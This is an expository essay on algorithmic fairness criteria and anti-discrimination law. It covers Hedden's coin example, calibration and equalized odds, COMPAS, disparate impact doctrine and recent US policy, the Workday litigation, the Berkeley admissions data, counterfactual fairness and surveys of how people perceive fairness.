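Everyone in a population receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Ten of the 20 people in each room then get heads, so the base rates are equal.

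The argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair predictor satisfies it.
2. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
3. This predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria.

It follows that none of the ten is necessary. The first premise follows from the meaning of "necessary". Hedden supports the second by saying that the predictor ignores the rooms, that the label is obviously the right thing to look at, and that the label is not a proxy for the room, since people were assigned to rooms purely by chance. No other method could be expected to predict as well. The third premise can be checked by counting. In room A, for example, 9 of the 12 people with 0.75 coins get heads, as does 1 of the 8 with 0.125 coins. The predictor therefore wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 people who get tails.

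| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
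| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two rooms to have equal values, and every one of these criteria is violated. Only calibration within groups holds, because a label of 0.75 means a 75% chance in either room. The impossibility theorems don't explain the violations, since the two rooms have equal base rates.

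One objection is that guessing how coins will land harms nobody, so the case cannot test fairness. Hedden replies that anyone who says this concedes that the predictor is fair, and that attaching prizes or penalties to the predictions would not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. He also offers a version without coins, in which real people are randomly assigned to two rooms and the predictor makes any calibrated prediction about them, such as whether they will repay a loan. Injustice may explain why some of them are poor risks, but the prediction does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

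Hedden acknowledges that people have been oppressed for their race but not for being in room B. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, make this difference part of their principle of fairness. It requires equal prospects only between groups that matter across much of social life, such as races and sexes, so a procedure that happened to favour people born on odd days would not violate it. Hedden's coin example does not refute a criterion restricted in this way, because which room someone is in, like whether they were born on an odd day, does not matter across much of social life.

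Hedden would locate the injustice in society or in how officials use the predictions, rather than in the predictor. He draws a comparison with a congestion charge, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could add exemptions, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. He accepts that the better remedy may be politically impossible or beyond the power of the company that builds the predictor. In that case, he says, there can be good reason to alter a predictor that is fair in itself.

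### Infra-marginality

The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B as in room A because room B contains more people near the threshold of 0.5. It treats people at this threshold, or margin, the same in both rooms. But an error rate is an average over everyone, including people far from the margin, and the rooms differ in how many such people they contain. Ian Ayres raised this problem, called infra-marginality, in 2002 in work on racial disparities in policing.

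It affects the training programme too. The threshold is the same for both groups, but 12 of A's 44 non-completers are above it, compared with only 6 of B's 62. The gap in false positive rates reflects how applicants are distributed between the bands, and would exist no matter how carefully the programme applied its rule.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that differences in error rates usually reflect the distribution of risk more than the quality of decisions. In the Broward County data, the police later arrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. Suppose a court detains anyone whose estimated risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. To equalise the false positive rates with the least overall harm, it would have to change the threshold to about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. It would then detain some white defendants while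 releasing black defendants who posed a greater risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that this could also hurt black communities, if the victims of those released mostly lived there.

A court could also lower the false positive rate for black defendants by using worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average score, which brought most of them below the threshold for detention. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. For black defendants, this fell from 0.76 to 0.57 by the time the false positive rates were equal, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The court would then be choosing which black defendants to detain largely by chance, rather than detaining the most dangerous ones.

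The false positive rate can even improve when a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose a court detains 300 of the 1,000 black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 30%. The police then start arresting black residents for minor drug offences. This adds 500 defendants who would not reoffend, and the court releases them all before trial. The false positive rate falls to 20% (300 of 1,500), although the court treats nobody better than before.

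This defence of a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are right. If biased arrest data inflate the estimates for black defendants, the common threshold holds them to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because they think bias affects those arrests less. That reduces the problem, but there is no separate record of who committed crimes, so we can't check how much bias remains.

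### Predictions from other people's data

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object to what Hedden infers from his second premise. They accept that his predictor is fair, but say that this is because it judges each person only by that person's own coin. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release a defendant repeatedly to see how often he reoffends, so COMPAS estimates his risk from the records of other people who resemble him.

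Viganò and colleagues illustrate the moral difference with two ways of pricing car insurance. One insurer bases a customer's premium on his own driving record, and the other bases it on the accidents of people of his age and sex. The second insurer makes him pay for other people's driving, which he cannot control. They think this conflicts with a duty to treat people as individuals. Stronger considerations can override the duty, as when a doctor uses statistics about a patient's group to choose the treatment most likely to save her life. Using other people's data therefore needs a justification, and part of that justification might be that the harm from errors does not fall disproportionately on one group. Equalized odds could then be necessary for predictions about people even though it is unnecessary for coins.

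Viganò and colleagues claim only that the coin example doesn't rule out equalized odds as a necessary condition of fairness. Will Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, thinks the example can be adapted to rule it out. Suppose that a factory makes coins in batches, all the coins in a batch have the same bias, and the label on each coin comes from tosses of other coins in its batch. Suppose also that society has decided to hand out some scarce resource by lottery, and uses these predictions to do it. The predictor now relies on data about other coins and its predictions have important consequences, but it still seems fair.

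The two insurers also differ less than they seem to. Viganò and colleagues attribute to Frederick Schauer the objection that individual evidence depends on generalisations too. An insurer has reason to use a customer's past accidents only if it believes that past accidents predict future ones, and it presumably learned that from other drivers. Moreover, if judging people by others' behaviour wrongs them, equalized odds does not remove the wrong, since the insurer would still judge everyone that way.

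### When equal error rates matter

A stronger case for equalized odds starts from what people deserve. Loi and colleagues propose that people who are equally deserving should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group:

E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j),

where *U* is the benefit, *j* is whatever justifies giving someone more or less of it, and *g* and *g′* are two groups. This becomes equalized odds when the decision itself is the benefit and the true outcome is what justifies it. Their example is a city that gives cash to families to keep children in school. If the children who ought to get help are those who would otherwise drop out, such children should have the same prospect of getting it whatever their race.

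An example that Loi and colleagues adapt from Robert Long shows how badly such people can fare under predictive parity. A grader marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students, giving each an A or a B. In both groups, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct. But the grader gives an A to only 3 Buddhists and to 300 Muslims. Among students whose papers deserve an A, 2 of 102 Buddhists get one, compared with 200 of 201 Muslims. A Buddhist who wrote an excellent paper still has an obvious complaint, even though the grades are equally accurate for both groups.

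The same principle can favour predictive parity instead. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that advises amateurs on whether they can safely drive a Formula 1 car. Here the harm comes from what happens on the track, so people who receive the same advice should face the same risk. In many cases the principle requires neither criterion, because the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. In the school case, Loi and colleagues accept the awkward result that, if black children are more likely to drop out, equal error rates mean the white children who receive cash will need it less, on average, than the black children who do.

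Castro points out in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) that equalized odds doesn't give every deserving person the same chance. Most algorithms always give the same output for the same inputs, so once a person's inputs are fixed, the chance of each decision is either zero or one. In the training programme, 86% of group A's potential completers get in, but nobody in the group has an 86% chance of admission, because high-band applicants are certain of a place and low-band applicants are certain of refusal. Castro would rather ask whether the decision would have been different if the person's race had been different. Loi and colleagues keep the statistical comparison, but treat it as a claim about the prospects of a typical member of each group, not about each person's chances.

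A defender of equalized odds can also question what Hedden counts as an error. Four of the people in room B with 0.6 coins get tails, so they appear in the table as false positives. But when the predictor read their labels, nothing distinguished them from the six who would get heads. If a prediction is correct whenever it matches the side the person's coin favours, the predictor classified everybody correctly and both rooms have error rates of zero. The predictor then satisfies equalized odds, so the example doesn't count against it. This way of counting errors suits a criminal trial, where the defendant is guilty or innocent before the verdict. It is harder to use for loans or bail, because an auditor can observe who repaid or was arrested again, but not what each person's chances had been.

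### What calibration leaves out

Hedden's example does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but a programme can easily satisfy calibration while treating people badly. Suppose the training programme stops using its test and scores everyone by their group's base rate, 0.56 for A and 0.38 for B. These scores are perfectly calibrated within each group. If the programme then fills its 90 places with the highest scorers, it admits 90 people from A and nobody from B.

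Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a subtler version that never uses race. A bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But if most black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, the bank can still refuse nearly all of them, including those who would easily have qualified on their own records. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain areas.

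Fairness may not require calibration either. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Treatment is cheap and lead poisons children, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so the same score indicates a higher risk for them than for white homeowners, which means the scores aren't calibrated. Yet every house gets treated and nobody has a reasonable complaint. Loi and Heitz (2022) likewise conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that uncalibrated scores discriminate only in some settings, depending on whether they leave one group worse off.

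The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that each person belongs to many groups. In her example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% risk. The score is calibrated by race and by age, so 80% of white people with an 8 have the predicted outcome, as do 80% of 20-year-olds with an 8. But the figure is 67.5% for women with an 8 and 70% for white women aged 20 with an 8. Calibration by race does not establish which of these figures is Emily's risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

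COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race but, like other risk scores that ignore sex, they overstate the risk women pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

Developers can calibrate a score for more groups at once, including combinations such as young white women, but they can't calibrate it for every possible group unless the score is perfect. As Hu notes, you can always make a group of everyone the score gets wrong, and the score won't be calibrated for that group. Her argument refutes the claim that calibration by race determines what an individual's score means. A more modest reason to calibrate by race is that without it, a judge who knows only a defendant's score and race can predict better by taking race into account, and so has an incentive to treat people with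 the same score differently.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher instead takes these counterexamples to show that the criteria are better understood as evidence about fairness than as conditions of it. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer may wear gloves and an innocent person may have owned the knife. Similarly, a gap in false positive rates can be a reason to suspect unfairness without constituting it. Hedden allows that the criteria he rejects might serve as evidence, but Fleisher makes this their main role.

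The strength of the evidence depends on what else the auditor knows. Suppose a credit score is meant to help people judge whether they can afford a loan, and the groups have different repayment rates. A fair score of this kind should be calibrated, and the impossibility theorems then imply that its error rates will differ between groups. An auditor who finds this difference learns nothing about whether the score is fair. If the score is not calibrated, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

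On this view, how a designer removes a gap also matters. One could equalise the false positive rates of COMPAS by raising white defendants' scores, but black defendants would face the same risk of wrongful detention as before. Fleisher compares this to sticking one's head in the sand, which changes the evidence of danger but not the danger. This is a risk for anyone who uses a criterion as an optimisation target, because an optimiser will meet the target in whatever way is easiest.

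Fleisher nevertheless thinks that the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is strong evidence of unfairness, and that it outweighs the evidence from calibration because it bears on who goes to jail unnecessarily. This seems at odds with what he says about the credit score, since COMPAS is also calibrated and the base rates also differ. The two judgements are consistent only if they concern different things. Given the base rates, one would expect a calibrated score to produce this gap, so the gap is little evidence against the score. It can still be evidence against the wider system of policing, courts and unequal opportunity that produced those base rates, and Fleisher thinks an auditor should judge that system too.

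Anyone who has seen the training programme's table of bands can calculate the false positive rates of 27% and 10% from it alone, so the gap between them is not evidence that the programme applied its rule unfairly. An outsider who knew only the two rates would have good reason to ask how the programme chose its students. Either person might still ask whether the test measures ability equally well in both groups, which comparing these rates cannot settle.

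## Discrimination as a moral and legal idea

The rejected applicant from group B might say that the training programme discriminated against her. She could mean that it treated her worse because she belongs to B, which is a claim about why it rejected her. Or she could mean that its test puts people from B at a disadvantage without justification. We can't tell from the selection rates of 60% and 30% whether she is right in either sense. The same rates could result if the test measured ability well, if a clerk had secretly lowered the marks of applicants from B, or if half the questions concerned a hobby that is popular in A and useless on the course. Equal rates wouldn't rule out discrimination either, since a clerk might lower B's marks just enough to cancel a lead that B had earned.

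### What makes discrimination wrong

The most familiar explanation of why discrimination is wrong is that it relies on irrelevant traits. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a case that this explanation doesn't cover. If women are less likely than men to meet a fire service's strength requirement, sex is statistically relevant. It would still be wrong to turn all women away when the service could give every applicant a fitness test.

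Another explanation is that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. The chapter distinguishes prejudice, a decision-maker's belief that a group is inferior, from actions that demean a group whatever the decision-maker believes. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman defends the view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Suppose a head teacher seats pupils by surname or by race. Neither trait has anything to do with learning, but given the history of segregation, only seating by race marks some of the children as inferior.

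If prejudice is what makes discrimination wrong, an unintended gap between groups is at most evidence of hidden prejudice. On Hellman's view, intentions don't matter, but a gap alone still doesn't make a test wrong. The training programme's test would have to convey that people from B have lower standing, and an exam on which they happen to score lower usually doesn't.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. On this view, an unintended gap matters as much as a deliberate one that does the same harm. Discrimination that turns out to be harmless is a problem for this view. Suppose an employer rejects a woman out of contempt for her race, and the next day she finds a better job that she would otherwise have missed. The employer seems to have wronged her even though she is better off.

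Others think discrimination is wrong when it helps keep a group in a lower position across society, one of the wrongs Sophia Moreau describes in *Faces of Inequality* (2020). This view explains why a gap between races matters more than the same gap between left-handed and right-handed people. An unintended gap counts if it adds to a wider pattern, so whoever runs the programme would have to find out how people from B fare in schools and jobs elsewhere. But a man whom a nursing college rejects for being a man also has a complaint, which is hard to explain by the subordination of men.

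Compounding injustice is the account that bears most directly on accurate predictions. Suppose people from B score lower because the state illegally underfunded their schools. The test may predict completion accurately, but by relying on it the programme makes people worse off because someone has already wronged them. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that this objection doesn't depend on inaccuracy and may be a reason to accept less accurate predictions. The strength of that reason depends on the harm less accurate predictions would do, including to applicants who would be admitted only to drop out.

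None of these accounts covers every case, and a designer who chooses a metric is partly choosing between them. To check for hidden prejudice, the designer needs evidence about how people made the decisions. If the concern is subordination or compounded injustice, the designer needs evidence about the society where the system will operate.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, supports both of the rejected applicant's claims. A claim of disparate treatment alleges that an employer treated someone worse because of a protected attribute. The employer need not dislike the group. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make its female employees pay more than men into a pension fund. Women do live longer on average and so draw more from the fund, but the law protected each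 woman as an individual.

The doctrine of disparate impact dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

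*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion hostile to much of this doctrine, describes how a disparate-impact case proceeds. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that it was not enough for workers to show that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. They also had to identify which hiring practice had produced this difference.

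The employer must then show that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Title VII also covers training programmes. The applicant from B could point to the banding test, which admits 60% of A and 30% of B. The programme could reply that 80% of people in the high band complete the course, compared with 20% of those in the low band. She would then need to propose an alternative, perhaps another test that admits 50 people from A and 40 from B and still yields 72 expected completions. A quota of 45 places each would not qualify, because it would reduce expected completions by nine. It would also expose the programme to claims of disparate treatment from the 15 high-band applicants in A who lost their places.

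New Haven faced this conflict after white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who examines selection rates while building a model is therefore legally safer than one who changes people's scores afterwards, though the Court was not ruling on software.

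### Admissions at Berkeley in 1973

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. With nearly 13,000 applicants, chance could hardly explain the gap. But each department chose its own students, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked at the departments separately. These are the figures for the six largest.

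| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments, and only slightly worse in the other two. Their overall admission rate was lower because of where they applied. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, and each department's admission rate for women had stayed the same, about 52% of them would have got in. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

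The departmental figures badly weaken the claim that admissions committees treated women worse because they were women. They don't quite refute it, because the table doesn't include applicants' qualifications. If the women who applied to department D were much stronger than the men, near-equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias against them.

The figures give even less evidence about whether the burden on women was justified. Bickel and colleagues traced the overall gap to earlier schooling, which had steered women away from fields that required mathematics and towards more crowded ones. That explanation may absolve the admissions committees, but someone also decided how many places each department had. If the university had kept the departments that attracted women small for no good reason, the 14-point gap would be a fair measure of something the university controlled.

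Comparing applicants within departments therefore makes sense only if the choice of department is an acceptable explanation for the gap. An employer could pass the same test by promoting men and women at equal rates within each division, even while steering women into a badly paid one.

### Would the decision have been different?

Statistical comparisons such as these don't ask what would have happened to a particular woman had she been a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) built a definition around that question in *Counterfactual Fairness*. For a person in group A with inputs *x*, it requires

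P(D_A = 1 | x, A) = P(D_B = 1 | x, A),

where D_A is the decision the system makes about her as a member of A, and D_B is the decision it would have made had she belonged to B. Changing the entry in the "group" column is not enough. The designer needs a causal model of how group membership affects the other inputs, and must change those too, while holding fixed whatever group membership does not affect.

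Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People from B also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. For example, let a driver's liking for red be twice her aggression, plus 3 if she belongs to B, and let her expected accident costs be $100 times her aggression. A driver from B with an aggression of 1 has a liking for red of 5. If she had belonged to A, it would have been 2.

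An insurer that ignores group membership and charges $50 for each point of liking for red would charge her $250, but only $100 if she had belonged to A. To be counterfactually fair, the insurer could subtract 3 from the score of everyone in B before setting the price. She would then pay $100 whichever group she belonged to, which is also her expected cost to the insurer. But the insurer can make this correction only by using group membership, which violates blindness and might also count as disparate treatment.

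The definition depends on which effects of a trait one thinks a decision should ignore. If being a woman influenced which department someone applied to at Berkeley, an admissions system could fail the test even if every committee ignored sex, because as a man she might have applied to a department that was easier to get into. A designer can allow some causal paths from the trait to the decision and block others, but has to defend that choice, and people with different causal models will disagree about it.

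Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, arguing that nobody can vary a trait such as race and hold all else fixed. On her view, social facts such as a person's neighbourhood, schooling, family history and treatment by others are part of what makes race the category it is. If we imagine a black defendant as white but keep these facts the same, we have removed much of what race consists of from the comparison. Changing the facts as well means comparing two people with very different lives, and it is unclear why the law should treat them alike.

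The objection is weaker when the question is how someone reacted to a sign of race. An experimenter can change the name on a CV and send it to the same employer, and any difference in the replies is good evidence of disparate treatment. The studies of anonymised CVs similarly varied languages and hobbies, which are markers of ethnicity, not ethnicity itself. But counterfactual fairness requires knowing how a person's whole record would have differed if their race had been different, and no experiment can show that.

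### American policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and told the Attorney General to begin repealing the rules that applied it to recipients of federal money. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules that December. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also stopped investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected to the enforcement plan behind this change and cited the growing use of AI in hiring.

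In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. It read disparate impact as only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and tests are presumed to be job related.

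This would make business justification much easier. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical employer who wants to hire people who will accept a low salary. Selecting for that plausibly helps the business but has nothing to do with merit, and the test in *Griggs* was whether a requirement was related to job performance.

The opinion argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear being sued will quietly balance their workforces by race. It adds that the government may not pressure employers into doing what the government could not do itself. Its example is New Haven, but New Haven lost, which shows that the law already forbids such balancing without strong evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city's predicament still shows the incentives employers face. That is true, but a single city is little evidence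 of how often employers give in to them.

The opinion also describes race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if they are meant to change the racial balance. If courts agreed, a developer who chose one of two equally accurate models because it had a smaller racial gap might be breaking the law. Yet Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact, and an employer could hardly look for such an alternative without considering the gap.

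The statute has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face liability, because the opinion does not have the force of law. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. It maintains that disparate impact liability is constitutional and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. An employer may therefore face no federal investigation over a hiring tool but still have to defend it against a state or a private plaintiff.

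Evidence for such cases may become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforces, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reported that the agency also planned to rescind interpretive parts of the 1978 Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

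### The Workday litigation

In the most prominent test of these ideas on hiring software, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She cited the number of rejections, their timing (some came outside business hours, within an hour of his applying) and his allegation that Workday had trained its system on biased data.

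At that stage Mobley needed only a plausible allegation. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had the same independent chance, about one person in 2,700 would receive 100 rejections in a row. But chances vary greatly between people and jobs, and the platform has so many users that thousands might have such a record without any discrimination. Rapid rejections suggest that software made the decision, but they don't show what the software responded to.

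Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". This answers a charge of disparate treatment, but it is a much weaker answer to a charge of disparate impact, which doesn't require the software to know anyone's race or age. The plaintiffs argue that the tools could discriminate through proxies. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically black institution, and another plaintiff alleges that the tools can penalise signs of illness such as medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that Judge Lin allowed the illness claim to go ahead in June 2026, along with claims under California law.

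In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination against Workday, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

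Workday's latest arguments are mostly about causation. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's claim that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. Workday adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected, so they would report rejections whether or not the features made a difference. A useful comparison would need selection rates by age for everyone who applied, with and without the features, but Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

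### European law

European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination does not require an intention to discriminate. In a British case decided in 1990, when the United Kingdom was a member, a council had given free swimming to anyone of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife of the same age got in free. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only meant to help pensioners. Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithmic proxies could also count as direct discrimination. The distinction matters because an employer can usually justify indirect discrimination but, outside a few listed exceptions, cannot justify direct discrimination.

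EU law can also require a stronger justification than US law does. A Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering, but placed them below two metres elsewhere. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that even if nothing else would prevent tampering equally well, the practice could be unlawful if the disadvantage to residents, who could not read their meters and felt stigmatised, outweighed the company's aims. The Court left the final decision to a Bulgarian court.

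Suppose the training programme could switch to a test that admits 50 people from A and 40 from B but yields 71 expected completions instead of 72. An American plaintiff would struggle to argue that this test is equally effective, but a European court could ask whether one extra completion justified the burden on B.

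## What people judge to be fair: the experiments

A court would apply the law to decide whether one extra completion justifies the burden on B. Researchers have asked members of the public to make similar choices, partly to find out which formal criterion, if any, matches what people mean by "fair".

### Equal selection rates in a forced choice

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) ran an early experiment, reported in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*. They assigned 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, to each of two scenarios. One was about predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the other about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten invented people with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions that two equally accurate algorithms had made about them. Participants had to say which algorithm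 was more discriminatory.

Suppose three of five women and three of five men will reoffend. The first algorithm flags three people of each sex, but both its mistakes are about women. The second makes one mistake about each sex, but flags four women and two men. Someone who calls the second algorithm more discriminatory seems to be comparing how often each sex is flagged, while someone who picks the first seems to be comparing mistakes.

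A single answer reveals little about a person's view of fairness, so each participant answered up to 20 questions. Software chose each question to distinguish as quickly as possible between four criteria: statistical parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). It first treated the four as equally likely to explain the participant's answers, then revised the probabilities after every answer.

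In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, statistical parity clearly matched the judgements of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants did not clearly fit any of the four. The researchers had predicted that most people would care about false positive and false negative rates in the crime scenario and about accuracy in the cancer scenario.

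Parity is also the only one of the four criteria that a person can apply without looking at the true outcomes, so a participant who ignored half the display to save time could appear to believe in parity. To make the other criteria easier to use, Srivastava and colleagues tried a version that calculated all four, with 20 people per scenario. Parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 on crime, but only 9 of the 20 on cancer. They describe both results as majorities, though 9 of 20 is less than half. One participant wrote afterwards that the task raised the hard question "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

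The participants were also unusually liberal (74%, compared with 33% of Americans), but this probably matters less, because parity matched the judgements of 74% of the conservatives and 80% of the liberals on crime.

### Gaps with a stated cause

Those participants knew nothing about why the groups might differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave people some of that information. Their 85 participants answered 28 questions about a hospital system that predicts cancer in two races, A and B. The questions varied in what they said about how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone, and about how much data the hospital had on each race. There were seven versions of the accuracy information and four of the data information, including versions that left it out.

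In one question, the model for A was right 88% of the time and the model for B 78%, and there was three times as much data on A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7.

| Final system | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both match the better model | 88% | 88% |
| Both match the average | 83% | 83% |
| Each race keeps its own level | 88% | 78% |

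When the separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to the two systems that treated the races equally. When they had no information about the separate models, they rated the first system highest. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the system that preserved the difference got the highest average rating.

Tong and colleagues equalised accuracy across races, not selection rates. A system can be 88% accurate for both races while flagging 30% of one and 10% of the other. The researchers conclude that their participants did not equate fairness with "simple statistical parity", but nobody in the study compared selection rates, so the result can't contradict the earlier finding about those rates.

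Ratings also depended on how much data there was for each race. When the race with more data had the more accurate model, participants' ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly, but when it had the less accurate model, they rated the system that preserved the accuracy gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. A shortage of data looks like a fault the hospital could correct, whereas lower accuracy for a race with plentiful data suggests that cancer is harder to detect in that race.

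The preference for preserving gaps is puzzling, because the first system gives B ten more points of accuracy and leaves A no worse off. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models as a baseline and judged the final system by how far it departed from that baseline. Some participants may also have doubted that the first system was achievable. The evidence for this preference is weak, since the difference between the two systems' ratings was mostly not statistically significant.

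Tong and colleagues recruited a technically trained sample through computer science mailing lists and graduate dormitories at their university, and through LinkedIn groups for data scientists. The sample had 85 participants, and another 295 people started the survey but did not finish it or failed attention checks. Of the 85, 52 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. People who know how training data affects a model may be more willing than others to accept the data as an explanation for a gap.

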